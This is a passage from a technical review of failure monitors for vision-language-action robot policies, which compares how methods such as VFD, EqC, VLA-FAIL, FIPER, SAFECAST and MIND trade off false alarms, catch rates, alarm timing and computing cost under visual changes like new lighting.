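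ACE, or action-chunk entropy, comes from the 2025 study that introduced RND-OE, where it is one half of a combined monitor called FIPER. It measures how much the sampled chunks differ from each other at a single planning step. The computer divides space into a grid and, for each future action, counts how many of the sampled gripper positions fall into each cell:

ACE = −(1/H) Σₜ Σ_b Pₜ(b) log₂ Pₜ(b)

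H is the number of actions in the chunk, and Pₜ(b) is the share of samples in cell b at action t. With 32 samples, the score is 0 if they all fall in one cell and 5 if each falls in a different cell. An even split between two good routes gives 1, so ACE can rise simply because there is more than one good route.

Römer and colleagues set the cell size to 3% of the range that the samples span, because this worked better than a fixed size. The score from this version of ACE therefore depends on how the samples cluster within that range but not on how wide the range is, so doubling every distance between the samples would not change it.

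Their own method, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), compares two copies of the policy. Both copies start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same demonstrations, but in separate training runs. The method applies to policies that use flow matching to turn noise into an action chunk in a series of small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which determines how the current draft of the chunk changes. The monitor gives the acting copy's drafts to the second copy and compares the two velocities:

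VFD = Σₛ s/(1 − s) · Δs · average ‖v₁(xₛ) − v₂(xₛ)‖²

Here s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished chunk, xₛ is the draft at s, and Δs is the gap between the points checked. By default, the monitor checks the drafts at s = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The factor s/(1 − s) rises from 0.25 to 4 over these points, so the monitor gives the most weight to disagreement about nearly finished drafts.

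That factor comes from a proof by Römer and colleagues about the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that, for two flow-matching models, the divergence equals the integral of s/(1 − s) times the average squared difference in velocity. For example, both calculations give 2 for two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are 2 apart. The score therefore estimates how much the two copies differ in the full range of motions they might produce. If the demonstrations contain two good routes, both copies should learn both routes, so the score should be low even though ACE would be high. The proof assumes exact velocity fields, so the result is only approximate for trained networks.

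Römer and colleagues avoided a second training run by making the second copy from the policy's own weights, adding random noise in proportion to how much the weights in each part of the network vary. They assume that a small change to the weights will have little effect on a motion that is well supported by the training data.

### Fewer false alarms, but later ones

The three action-based monitors scored the same simulated rollouts as the novelty detectors, with thresholds set in the same way.

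| Kind of change | False alarms, STAC | False alarms, ACE | False alarms, VFD | Catch rate, STAC | Catch rate, ACE | Catch rate, VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 21% | 32% | 34% | 59% | 84% | 94% |
| Background | 22% | 27% | 40% | 58% | 76% | 94% |
| Camera position | 37% | 26% | 46% | 72% | 73% | 90% |
| Image noise | 29% | 33% | 34% | 63% | 81% | 94% |
| Object layout | 23% | 16% | 23% | 63% | 65% | 86% |
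| Robot's starting pose | 27% | 20% | 35% | 68% | 72% | 91% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 34% | 65% | 75% | 92% |

VFD's advantage over the novelty detector logpZO was largest when the lighting changed: VFD flagged 34% of successful runs and logpZO flagged 73%. The gap was smaller when the camera was moved, at 46% for VFD and 68% for logpZO. VFD also had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 79%, compared with 75% for ACE, 70% for STAC and 68% for logpZO.

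Even so, all three false-alarm averages are well above the level of about 14% that calibration should have kept them to if the scenes had not changed. Planned motions were therefore less stable under visual change than the basic idea assumes. Some of SmolVLA's successes in the altered scenes were probably near-failures in which the robot hesitated or its planned motions shifted.

The action-based monitors were slower to raise alarms than the novelty detectors. In the failures each monitor caught, the first alarm came on average after 32% of the length of the task's longest rollout for VFD, 35% for STAC and 44% for ACE, compared with 13% and 11% for the novelty detectors. In the longest tasks, VFD's alarm would come about 100 actions after logpZO's. Some delay is unavoidable, since a plan may look normal until something goes wrong.

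On the physical robot with new objects in the background, the false-alarm rates were even lower, but STAC and ACE missed most of the failures.

| Task | False alarms, STAC | False alarms, ACE | False alarms, VFD | Catch rate, STAC | Catch rate, ACE | Catch rate, VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate | 25% | 12% | 29% | 10% | 21% | 86% |
| Stack bowls | 15% | 21% | 1% | 0% | 38% | 64% |
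| Brick in drawer | 12% | 12% | 10% | 3% | 9% | 30% |
| Average | 17% | 15% | 13% | 4% | 22% | 60% |

The averages are all below the roughly 18% that calibration allows in familiar scenes, so the fruit and pans seem to have caused few extra false alarms. But STAC flagged a larger share of the successes than of the failures, so its alarms were misleading here.

Of the three, only VFD has a good case for replacing a novelty detector, but its advantage on the physical robot is inconsistent. Its balanced accuracy was 73%, against 70% for logpZO and 69% for RND-OE. On the drawer task it reached only 60%, against 71% for logpZO.

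A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms, so a fair comparison matches the two monitors' false-alarm rates. If an operator ignored logpZO's alarms at random until it stopped only 13% of successful runs, as VFD does, it would catch about 23% of failures, compared with VFD's 60%. If the operator instead added random alarms to VFD until it stopped 51% of successful runs, as logpZO does, it would catch about 78% of failures, compared with logpZO's 90%. VFD is therefore the better choice when avoiding unnecessary halts matters more than catching every failure, and logpZO may be better when catching failures matters more.

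The novelty detectors have an even larger advantage in early warning. On the physical robot, VFD's first alarm came after 51% of the longest rollout, compared with 14% for logpZO. The longest rollout was 500 actions at 15 actions per second, so the alarms came after 17 and 5 seconds. Römer and colleagues also report a score that gives more credit for earlier detections. It was 0.64 for logpZO, 0.61 for RND-OE and 0.58 for VFD on the physical robot.

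STAC's results also vary widely between policies. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-Plus with two stronger policies, and the area under its precision-recall curve averaged 1.00 for X-VLA and 0.45 for π0.5. When X-VLA controlled a physical robot, STAC scored 0.18 on a drawer task, below the 0.29 expected from random scores, and 0.98 on a cup-stacking task. A good result on one task therefore doesn't show that STAC will work on another.

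### Agreeing on the wrong motion

These scores compare the policy with itself or with a close copy, not with what the task requires. Suppose the bowl stood on the left in every demonstration, the policy learned to reach left, and someone then moves the bowl to the right. The sampled chunks all go left, each new plan continues the last one, and a second copy trained on the same demonstrations also goes left. STAC, ACE and VFD therefore all stay low even though the gripper misses the bowl.

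OpenVLA-OFT made this kind of mistake when it kept fetching the soup after the instruction had changed. Two copies of a policy with the same pretraining and demonstrations are likely to share such a habit, so their agreement is weak evidence that the action is right.

Römer and colleagues found signs of this in a separate test of how well each score, computed from the first camera images, predicts a policy's success rate on a task. ACE was correlated with success in the wrong direction for FastWAM, whose sampled motions tended to vary more on tasks where it did well (a rank correlation of 0.29 between entropy and success). VFD was correlated in the right direction for all three policies tested, but the link was weaker for FastWAM, at 0.44, than for SmolVLA, at 0.71.

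Many failures in familiar scenes also come with little disagreement. On Push-T, the block-pushing task with unaltered scenes, VFD caught only 38% of failures and flagged 11% of successes, though this was better than any other monitor in the test.

Seligmann and colleagues describe several failures in which a robot's motion can remain consistent. The robot may stop with apparent confidence, ignore the instruction, or fall back on default motions that don't fit the scene. It may also keep repeating a failed grasp, which can produce smooth, predictable plans. To catch these failures reliably, a monitor would need some information about the goal, such as whether the bowl has reached the plate.

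### Energy consistency in EqC

EqC, published by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, changes how the policy generates motions so that the process can be checked. The network learns an energy E(x, z), a single number for an action chunk x given the camera images, instruction and robot state z, where the paper treats higher values as better. The policy starts from random noise and changes the chunk in ten steps, each in the direction that increases the energy fastest.

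Training fixes how much the energy should rise along the way. Let a be a demonstrated chunk, ε a random starting point and xₜ the point a fraction t of the way from ε to a. If the network has learned its training target perfectly, then

E(a, z) − E(xₜ, z) = ‖a − ε‖² · C(t)

where C(t) is a fixed curve that falls from 3.6 at the start to 0 at the end. At run time there is no demonstrated chunk, so the monitor uses the policy's own final chunk, x̂, in its place. For each intermediate chunk xₖ, it works out the fraction τₖ of the journey completed, then checks the energy still to be gained against the curve:

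U = average over k of | (E(x̂, z) − E(xₖ, z)) / ‖x̂ − x₀‖² − C(τₖ) |

Halfway through, for example, the curve is at 1.6. If the remaining gain divided by the squared distance is 1.9, the error at that step is 0.3. In the tests on physical robots, the alarm threshold for the average error was 0.2.

The score should be less sensitive to lighting than the energy itself, because the subtraction would cancel any amount that a new lamp added equally to the energy of every chunk. It would not remove a change in the shape of the energy landscape, which a lamp could also cause. Zhang and colleagues also tested the final energy alone as a failure score. Its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.65, hardly better than chance at the low end, which they attribute to energy levels that differ widely between scenes.

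The test of the full score used a version of π0 and 12,030 rollouts from ordinary LIBERO tasks and all seven kinds of LIBERO-Plus change. The comparison method, Diff-DAgger, adds noise to the motion the policy generates and measures the network's error in predicting how to remove that noise.

| Policy and score | AUROC | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 with Diff-DAgger | 0.843 | 61.3% | 10.2% |
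| EqC policy with Diff-DAgger | 0.889 | 72.8% | 8.8% |
| EqC policy with energy consistency | 0.924 | 77.9% | 8.5% |

More than two thirds of the improvement in the catch rate appears in the second row, where the policy is different but the type of score is the same. Switching to the energy score adds the last five points.

The false-alarm rate of 8.5% is not comparable with the 34% for VFD. Römer and colleagues set their thresholds in unaltered scenes and then changed the scenes. Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold that gave about 10% false alarms on a random 10% of the combined rollouts, a sample that included failures and all kinds of altered scene. The remaining 90% came from the same mixture, so a false-alarm rate near 10% was expected there too. Zhang and colleagues also required 11 consecutive planning steps above the threshold to raise an alarm, while the VFD test required only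 one.

The combined result implies that the false alarm rate in altered scenes averaged at most 11%. This limit assumes that every false alarm occurred in those scenes, which accounted for about 78% of the successful runs, based on the policy's published success rates. The rate could be higher for one kind of change, such as lighting, if it was lower for others. To get the same result elsewhere, an operator would need labelled runs under the changes the robot will meet, which are much harder to collect than a few successes on a familiar table.

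Zhang and colleagues also used the score to decide when an expert should take over a physical robot. The expert finished the task, and the recording became training data for the next version of the policy. Success rose from 0% to an average of 96.7% in block stacking after 30 such recordings, and from 30% to 98.3% in garment folding after 12. With a skilled operator deciding when to take over, and the same starting policy and amount of data, success reached only 58.3% in block stacking and 55.0% in garment folding. With Diff-DAgger alarms on a different policy, it reached 80.0% and 81.7%.

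In another folding experiment, the expert was a robot agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agent had first practised the task and learned to take over partway through. After six of the agent's recordings, the policy succeeded in all 20 test attempts, up from a 30% success rate.

These results are good evidence that the alarms came at useful moments for collecting data. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, because a takeover the robot did not need still produces a usable recording, but it wastes the time of an operator who wants the robot to work alone.

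### VLA-FAIL and the cost of an either-or alarm

VLA-FAIL, published in June 2026, joins a novelty score to an action score. The novelty score is the last-layer Mahalanobis distance described earlier. The action score, action chunk consistency, is a simpler relative of STAC. It needs only the one chunk that the policy has already generated, and it compares the unexecuted part of the previous plan with the start of the new one:

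difference = average of |old position − new position| / range of motion

Dividing by the range of motion makes the same disagreement between plans count for more when the robot moves slowly. If the old and new plans put the gripper 2 cm apart, the scaled difference is 0.2 during a 10 cm movement and 1 during a 2 cm movement. The monitor then smooths the result by giving each new value a weight of 10% and the running score 90%. A sudden, lasting disagreement therefore takes seven planning steps to raise the score halfway to its new level, which is one reason these alarms can come late.

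The two scores catch different failures. In a toy-kitchen task with π0.5, Seligmann and colleagues found that chunk consistency caught 89% of failures and the feature distance caught 1%. In a drawer task with X-VLA, the feature distance caught 96% and chunk consistency caught 40%. They report that chunk consistency works best when a failing robot moves in rapid jerks, and that the feature distance does better when the robot repeats the same attempt.

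VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either its chunk consistency score or its feature distance score is too high, so it keeps the false alarms of both. In the drawer task with π0.5, chunk consistency flagged 25% of successful runs, feature distance flagged 12%, and the combination flagged 33%. The combination also caught 69% of failures, compared with 50% for chunk consistency alone and 61% for feature distance alone. Adding an action score in this way can't reduce false alarms from new lighting, because the feature distance can still trigger the alarm by itself.

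The LIBERO-Plus results give only indirect evidence of how the feature distance behaves under harmless visual change. Seligmann and colleagues report them by task group, with lighting, background and the other changes mixed together. Their accuracy figures imply that the feature distance flagged between 1% and 8% of successes, depending on the policy and task group, and that VLA-FAIL flagged between 6% and 14%. (The published columns for the feature distance and STAC appear to be swapped, since VLA-FAIL otherwise catches fewer failures than one of its own parts. Both columns give false-alarm rates in the 1–8% range.)

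These rates are far lower than the 63% for logpZO, but the thresholds again came from successful runs in the altered test scenes, 100 for each task group. Calibrating to a 5% target would keep false alarms near 5% even if every new lamp raised the distance sharply. The paper's main text also describes the policies as official checkpoints trained on ordinary LIBERO, while an appendix describes training on LIBERO-Plus data. If the appendix is right, both the policies and the distance had already been exposed to altered scenes.

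The areas under the precision-recall curve given earlier, 0.87 for X-VLA and 0.64 for π0.5, are more informative because they don't depend on a threshold. Random scores would give about 0.36 and 0.17, so the distance tended to be higher in failures than in successes, even among altered scenes. But the areas could be this high even if the distance rose under every new lamp, as long as it rose further when the robot failed.

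Even when the false-alarm rate was low, many of the alarms were false. On the LIBERO-Plus tasks that involve picking up different objects, VLA-FAIL flagged about 11% of π0.5's successful runs. Because π0.5 succeeded 88% of the time, 52% of the alarms were false.

### Computing costs

A robot has to finish scoring a plan before the plan is out of date. Römer and colleagues measured how much time several versions of VFD add to the physical robot's policy, which takes 170 milliseconds to plan without a monitor.

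| Version of VFD | Points checked | Chunks per plan | Extra time | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained copies | 4 | 8 | 251 ms | 78% |
| Two trained copies (default) | 4 | 8 | 89 ms | 73% |
| Two trained copies | 1 | 8 | 49 ms | 72% |
| Two trained copies | 1 | 1 | 32 ms | 70% |
| Policy and a noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 29 ms | 68% |

The robot executes 15 actions per plan at 15 actions per second, so it plans about once a second, and even the slowest version is fast enough. Training and storing the extra copies is the larger burden. The noisy copy avoids the extra training, and its accuracy is only two percentage points lower than that of the equivalent trained pair. But the amount of noise has to be chosen carefully. Römer and colleagues tried a grid of settings, and accuracy fell below 46%, worse than chance, when they disturbed the vision-language part of the network too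 strongly. Their 68% comes from the best of these settings, so it may be slightly too high.

STAC and ACE need many sampled action chunks but no second copy. With 32 samples, Seligmann and colleagues could not run either method fast enough to monitor π0.5 or X-VLA live, so they scored recordings afterwards. VLA-FAIL added 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77 milliseconds and 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136. It first needed about an hour of preparation on the training data.

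EqC needs no extra samples to compute its score because it reuses the steps that generate the motion. But those steps are slower than ordinary flow matching. On Zhang and colleagues' two-armed robot, average planning time rose from 432 to 544 milliseconds. EqC also requires retraining the policy with the energy objective, so an operator cannot simply add it to a robot already in service.

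## Can a monitor learn which visual changes do not matter?

A monitor can learn to discount some harmless visual changes, mainly when it is trained on successful and failed runs in varied scenes. The most promising failure predictor trained this way has published scores that imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 13% or less across the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, but it missed most failures on a physical robot. Other researchers require a second warning sign before an alarm, show the anomaly to a vision-language model, or ignore appearance and count failures.

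### Requiring a second warning sign

FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the novelty score RND-OE with ACE, which measures how much the policy's sampled plans differ. It adds up each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds at the same step. If a brighter lamp makes the image look unfamiliar but the policy's plans still agree, FIPER raises no alarm.

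The table shows averages over five tasks, with the first alarm as a share of the longest rollout.

| Monitor | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND-OE alone | 89% | 55% | 18% |
| ACE alone | 92% | 44% | 25% |
| FIPER | 92% | 35% | 30% |

Most of FIPER's advantage over ACE comes from one task, in which a robot pushed a chair under a table. FIPER's false-alarm rate on that task was 7%, compared with 40% for ACE, but the test had only 20 rollouts. In the three simulated tasks, which had 300 to 800 rollouts each, FIPER's rate was only one to three percentage points lower than ACE's.

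A joint alarm can't catch a failure that either of its parts misses. FIPER catches more failures than RND-OE in the table only because Römer and colleagues chose the best window and type of threshold separately for each monitor. Their comparison of threshold types shows the trade-off more clearly:

| Type of threshold | Both scores high: catch rate | Both scores high: false alarms | Either score high: catch rate | Either score high: false alarms |
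|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately at each step | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |
| Varies over time, with a guarantee | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| Constant, with a guarantee | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |

With a constant threshold, the joint condition kept false alarms to 13% but missed 41% of failures. The joint alarm keeps the guarantee on false alarms in familiar conditions because it can't go off more often than either part would alone.

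The first row also suggests why FIPER improved so little on ACE in simulation. Raising an alarm when either score crossed its threshold flagged 95% of successful runs, while ACE alone flagged 44%, so the novelty score must have crossed its threshold in at least about half of them. Requiring a condition that is met so often rules out few alarms.

None of these tests changed the lighting, but the later LIBERO-Plus results roughly indicate how FIPER would respond to a new lamp. With the same thresholds, a joint alarm would flag at most 32% of successes and catch at most 84% of failures, which are the rates for ACE alone. If the lamp kept the novelty score high throughout every run, FIPER would behave exactly like ACE. On the physical robot with new objects in the background, ACE alone missed most failures, so also requiring a high novelty score could not have produced a useful monitor.

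### Asking a vision-language model

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, use a vision-language model to decide which anomalies matter. Their system, FIDeL, first divides each camera image into patches and converts every patch into a list of features. For each moment of the task, it stores the average and spread of these features across the demonstrations. It then compares a new image with every stored moment using optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest match between two sets:

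score = min over t and γ of Σ γ(p, q) · cₜ(p, q)

Here cₜ(p, q) is the difference between patch q of the new image and patch p of the demonstrations at moment t. The matching γ determines how much of each new patch to pair with each demonstration patch, and all patches have equal weight.

Suppose an image has two patches, one showing a bowl and one showing bare table. If the bowl moves to the other patch, the matching with the smallest total distance pairs bowl with bowl and table with table, so the score stays near zero. If a new lamp changes the features of both patches by 3 units, the score rises to about 3. Matching therefore makes the score less sensitive to some object movements, which can matter for the task, but lighting changes can still raise it.

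When enough patches exceed their thresholds, FIDeL's second stage gives a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 a description of the task, the closest demonstration image, the current image and a heatmap of the unusual regions. The model then classifies the anomaly as benign or a failure. Benign anomalies include a person walking in the background and loose screws on the work surface.

Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on a soldering robot controlled by a learned policy, and on BotFails, a dataset of 646 videos in which people steered a robot through ten tasks. With the filter, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of the images that showed failures and 25.2% of those that didn't, apparently in the soldering task. They don't give the false alarm rate without the filter, but they report that the true negative rate fell by 23 percentage points when they counted benign anomalies as normal, and that the filter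 recovered much of this loss.

A soldering run can contain about 500 images. At a false alarm rate of 25.2% per image, almost every successful run could end in a false alarm if a single flagged image were enough to stop the robot. Fewer runs would end this way if the errors were concentrated in a few runs, or if the robot stopped only after several flagged images in a row.

The project's website gives a "weighted accuracy" of 77.7% for soldering, more than 20 points above logpZO's score. Despite its name, this is the ordinary share of images classified correctly. If the catch and false-alarm rates above come from the soldering task, about 74% of its images showed no failure, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored the same percentage.

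In one soldering run that Rolland and colleagues show in detail, the filter removed many false alarms but also dismissed some real failures as benign. They give no figure for the delay the filter adds, but they warn that its model needs a lot of computation and that frequent false alarms would slow the system down. A permanent change of lighting would be the worst case, because it could trigger a query for every image. Park and colleagues found that their own small detector ran more than 2,000 times as fast as a different monitor based on a vision-language model.

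A more basic limitation is that the vision-language model has no information about the policy. It can classify a moved camera as harmless to the task, but it cannot predict whether the move will make this policy reach for the wrong spot. It may detect the failure only after the gripper has missed the bowl.

### Learning from labelled failures

A detector trained on the outcomes of past runs can learn which changes matter to a particular policy. For example, SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) feeds the policy's internal activity, taken just before its final layer, into a small neural network called a probe. The probe learns from successful and failed rollouts to output a risk of failure at each step. VLA-Scope's second stage learns from outcomes in a similar way.

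The earlier example with two numbers shows what the probe can learn. Suppose it computes

risk = a · offset + b · brightness + c

Labelled failures help a probe handle lighting changes only if the lighting varied in the training runs. If those runs include bright scenes in which the robot succeeds as often as in darker ones, the best value of b is close to zero, and the lamp has little effect on the probe's output. If brightness never varied, the probe can fit the training runs just as well with a large b, because c can cancel its effect at the usual brightness. A new lamp could then set off an alarm even though the probe was trained on real failures.

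SAFE's original evaluation used some tasks from a simulated collection for training and others from the same collection for testing. It did not test whether a monitor can learn to ignore irrelevant visual changes, so a low false-alarm rate there is little evidence that the rate would stay low with new lamps or backgrounds.

Its labels are also imprecise. SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, even if the robot grasped a carrot perfectly and only missed the bowl at the end. Park and colleagues instead train their detector, Hide-and-Seek, by comparing the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one:

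loss = max(0, m − highest score in failure + highest score in success)

The loss is zero only if the failed run's peak score exceeds the successful run's by at least the margin m. Comparing peaks suits the problem of false alarms because a single high score is enough to flag a successful run. A second part of the loss encourages scores to stay low before the likely start of a failure and rise afterwards. The detector's balanced accuracy was up to 11.7 percentage points higher than the best competing classifier's. But the generalisation tests used held-out tasks, so these results do not show how the detector performs under new lighting.

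### A monitor built from named features

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIND, a method that makes the policy's internal activity easier to interpret before training a detector on it. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each list of activity values as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. It then applies a fixed rule to find features that are active almost only when a particular statement on its list is true, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper will close next", and discards the rest.

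For each remaining feature, the monitor records whether the feature is active, how often it has been active over three periods, and how often it switches on and off. A logistic regression combines these records into a failure score. In training, MIND leaves out the part of a failed run before the failure began, which avoids the labelling problem in SAFE. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm only if the score stays above the threshold for several images in a row.

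This selection could reduce false alarms from lighting, since a feature that only tracked the lamp would probably match none of the statements about manipulation. But a new lamp could still disturb the remaining features. For π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues report that their detector had an AUROC of 0.991 and half as many false alarms as a detector that uses all of the internal activity, which had an AUROC of 0.988. They also found that the features kept their meanings in new starting states and on a new task. Neither result shows that the false-alarm rate would stay low under new lighting.

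### Adding varied scenes

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by giving SAFE more varied examples. In simulation, the researchers added objects that the instruction did not mention and that did not block the arm's usual path. They also reworded instructions without changing the task. They ran the unchanged policy in these conditions, labelled the outcomes, and used the runs to train the probe, calibrate its thresholds, or both.

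They tested the simulated versions on LIBERO-Plus, which includes changes absent from the added runs, such as new lighting. The tests on a physical robot included new objects, clutter, lighting and starting positions. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the catch rate with the share of alarms that are correct, so a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Policy and setting | Alarm in every run | SAFE | Varied training | Varied calibration | Both (SAFECAST) |
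|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, physical robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, physical robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST scores higher than SAFE in every row, but for π0 on the physical robot it scores much lower than a monitor that raises an alarm in every run. F1 is a poor guide to false alarms because it does not count the successful runs that a monitor correctly leaves alone. When most runs fail, as OpenVLA's did, a monitor that always raises an alarm still gets a high F1.

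These F1 scores are also averages over target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, the rates that calibration aims for. Few operators would choose a target of 90%. At 10%, the F1 score for π0 in simulation was 0.807 with SAFE and 0.895 with SAFECAST. About 36% of the test runs failed, judging by the F1 score for raising an alarm in every run. At that failure rate, a monitor with an F1 of 0.895 can flag at most about 13% of successful runs, and one with an F1 of 0.807 at most about 27%. These limits are approximate because each F1 score averages 30 repetitions, but 13% is far below the novelty detectors' false-alarm rates in altered scenes.

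On the physical robot, the F1 score for π0 at the same target was only 0.303. A similar calculation puts the share of failures the monitor caught between 18% and 31%. The probe learned from 23 successful and 53 failed runs, which may be too few.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a "ROC-AUC", which they calculate differently from the usual AUROC. They find the catch rate and false-alarm rate at each calibration target, then measure the area under only the part of the curve that these points cover. A monitor that raises an alarm in every run scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5, because all of its points coincide. SAFE's score of 0.33 for π0 in simulation therefore does not mean that it was worse than chance.

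This measure can even increase when a monitor raises more false alarms. If a monitor always catches 80% of failures while its false-alarm rate ranges from 10% to 40%, the area is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the rate ranges from 10% to 70%, the area doubles to 0.48. The area also conflicts with the F1 score in the published results for π0 in simulation, where SAFECAST had a smaller area than SAFE up to the 10% target (0.067 against 0.116) but a higher F1 score at that target.

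It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from variety. The added runs raised the number of failures in the simulated π0 training data from 16 to 31, and more failures might have helped even in unaltered scenes. Rajaprakash and colleagues also discarded added training runs if the arm followed nearly the same path as in another added run of the same task with the same outcome. A harmless visual change should leave the arm's path much the same, so this step may have removed some of the best examples of changes to ignore.

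Adding the full set of visual and language changes did not help either, as the probe generally did worse than with only extra objects and reworded instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that detection may still get worse under changes that the added runs do not cover.

### Editing the image to test the policy

If an operator knows which parts of the image are irrelevant, the simplest remedy is to hide them from the monitor. FIDeL supports such masks, so an operator could exclude a doorway where people often walk past. A fixed mask does not work for an apple that may appear anywhere on the table, or for a new lamp, which also affects the relevant regions.

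A monitor could also test whether the policy's action depends on the unfamiliar region. It could replace the apple with bare table in a copy of the image, run the policy on both versions with the same random noise, and compare the planned motions. If the robot would move 10 cm towards the bowl either way, the apple probably doesn't matter at that moment. If the motion changes from 10 cm to 14 cm, the policy is reacting to the apple, though the attempt might still succeed.

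The replacement has to look realistic. Mahato and Ren's black rectangle made OpenVLA fail far more often, so a crude mask can disturb the policy more than the apple does. Each edited image also requires another run of the policy. The test has to be repeated as the arm moves, because an apple that is irrelevant now may be in the way later.

In a related test inside the network, Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at a high value while the robot ran and checked whether the arm's motion matched the feature's name. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 kinds of motion, with the share of steps in the named direction rising from 0–25% to 92–100%. The test shows that a feature can influence the action. Someone could run the same test on features that respond to lighting to see whether they influence the action at all.

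### Counting failures instead of judging images

Farid and colleagues look only at a policy's results, so they don't need to determine which visual changes matter. They first train the policy in a way that gives a proven upper limit on how badly it performs on average in familiar conditions. For a grasping robot, this is a limit on the failure rate. After training on 500 simulated mugs, the limit was 10%, with 99% confidence.

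The robot then makes n attempts in the new conditions. Let C be the average cost of those attempts and L the limit from training. If C is above L, the chance of seeing results at least this bad without a real decline in performance is at most

exp(−2n(C − L)²)

The method flags a shift when this value is 5% or less. A new lamp that doesn't change the failure rate should therefore rarely trigger it, even if the images look very strange. In a simulated drone test, Farid and colleagues found that two detectors based on a network's confidence reacted to task-irrelevant changes, while their own detector did not.

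The formula also shows why the method cannot protect the first attempt. If that attempt fails, C is 1 and the value is exp(−2 × 0.9²), or about 20%, which is not enough evidence. Even if the proven limit were zero, one failure would give 13.5%. And even if one failure were enough, the method could not stop a failing run, because an attempt's cost is known only after the attempt ends.

Two failures in a row would bring the value down to 4%. In the experiments, the method detected the switch from mugs to bowls after four attempts in simulation and three on a physical arm. Smaller declines take much longer to detect. If the failure rate rose to 30%, the method would need about 38 attempts, of which roughly 11 would fail.

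The method can also find that performance is no worse than in training, and an operator could take this as a sign that it is safe to recalibrate a novelty detector under the new lamp. This finding takes far more evidence when the policy is good. Suppose the policy has been proven to fail at least 5% of the time in familiar conditions. It would take about 600 attempts under the new lamp to reach the same 5% threshold, even with no failures. Until then, the method returns "unknown".

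Applying the method to a large VLA is even harder, because the proof requires a special training procedure. In the grasping experiment, that procedure adjusted only the distribution of ten random inputs and left the network's weights fixed. An operator with a ready-made VLA could instead estimate a limit from a separate set of test runs in familiar conditions, then count failures in new conditions. This would still take several attempts, but nobody would have to decide in advance which visual changes are harmless.

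## Do robust policies make novelty alarms obsolete?

When a policy is robust, a novelty alarm is a poor reason to stop the robot. The novelty score can still be useful as one input to another decision, such as whether to attempt a task.

### The argument for dropping them

Several research groups argued in 2026 that a monitor should look for signs of failure instead of novelty, because a generalist policy often succeeds in unfamiliar scenes and often fails in familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues, who give the most detailed argument, call a takeover "unnecessary and disruptive" when the policy can handle an unfamiliar scene by itself. They add that many failures in ordinary scenes come from slipping contacts, blocked views and small control errors that build up.

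Zhu and colleagues' results support the point about unfamiliar scenes. They tested OpenVLA on ten tasks with seven kinds of change, and ran each of the 70 combinations 20 times. The policy succeeded at least once and failed at least once in every combination, so knowing the task and the kind of change was never enough to predict a run's outcome with certainty.

But a signal that cannot predict failure alone may still carry some information. The success rates and error rates that Römer and colleagues published make it possible to work out how much a logpZO alarm changes the chance of failure:

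| Test | Failure rate over all runs | After an alarm | Without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved camera | 66% | 74% | about 6% |
| New lighting | 40% | 48% | about 0% |
| Push-T, unaltered scenes | 80% | 85% | 79% |

In the altered scenes, an alarm raised the chance of failure by only about eight percentage points. The absence of an alarm was much more informative, since nearly all the runs without one succeeded, probably because their changes were mild. But only 12% of the moved-camera runs and 16% of the lighting runs raised no alarm. On Push-T, where the scenes were familiar, neither an alarm nor its absence changed the chance of failure much.

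Robust policies therefore do make novelty alarms obsolete as a reason to halt the robot. An alarm that raises the chance of failure by eight percentage points rarely justifies a stop unless the failure rate alone already does, and as policies improve, nearly all such alarms become false. The novelty score may still be useful, however. Seligmann and colleagues also call novelty detection insufficient, but they kept a novelty score as half of their monitor.

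### What the 2025 evidence showed

A year earlier, novelty looked like one of the best failure signals. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores in 2025, and their own, logpZO, performed best. The simulated tasks were putting a square nut on a peg, moving a can between bins, passing a hammer from one arm to another, and assembling a frame with a tool hanging from it. They tested each task in familiar conditions and with the camera raised by 10 cm during the run. The tasks on a physical robot were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill.

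The simulations gave 16 comparisons across two measures of accuracy. LogpZO scored best in nine or ten of them (the paper gives both figures), and STAC in four. On the physical robot, logpZO scored best in seven of 12 comparisons, but STAC was too slow to be included. The highest average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot.

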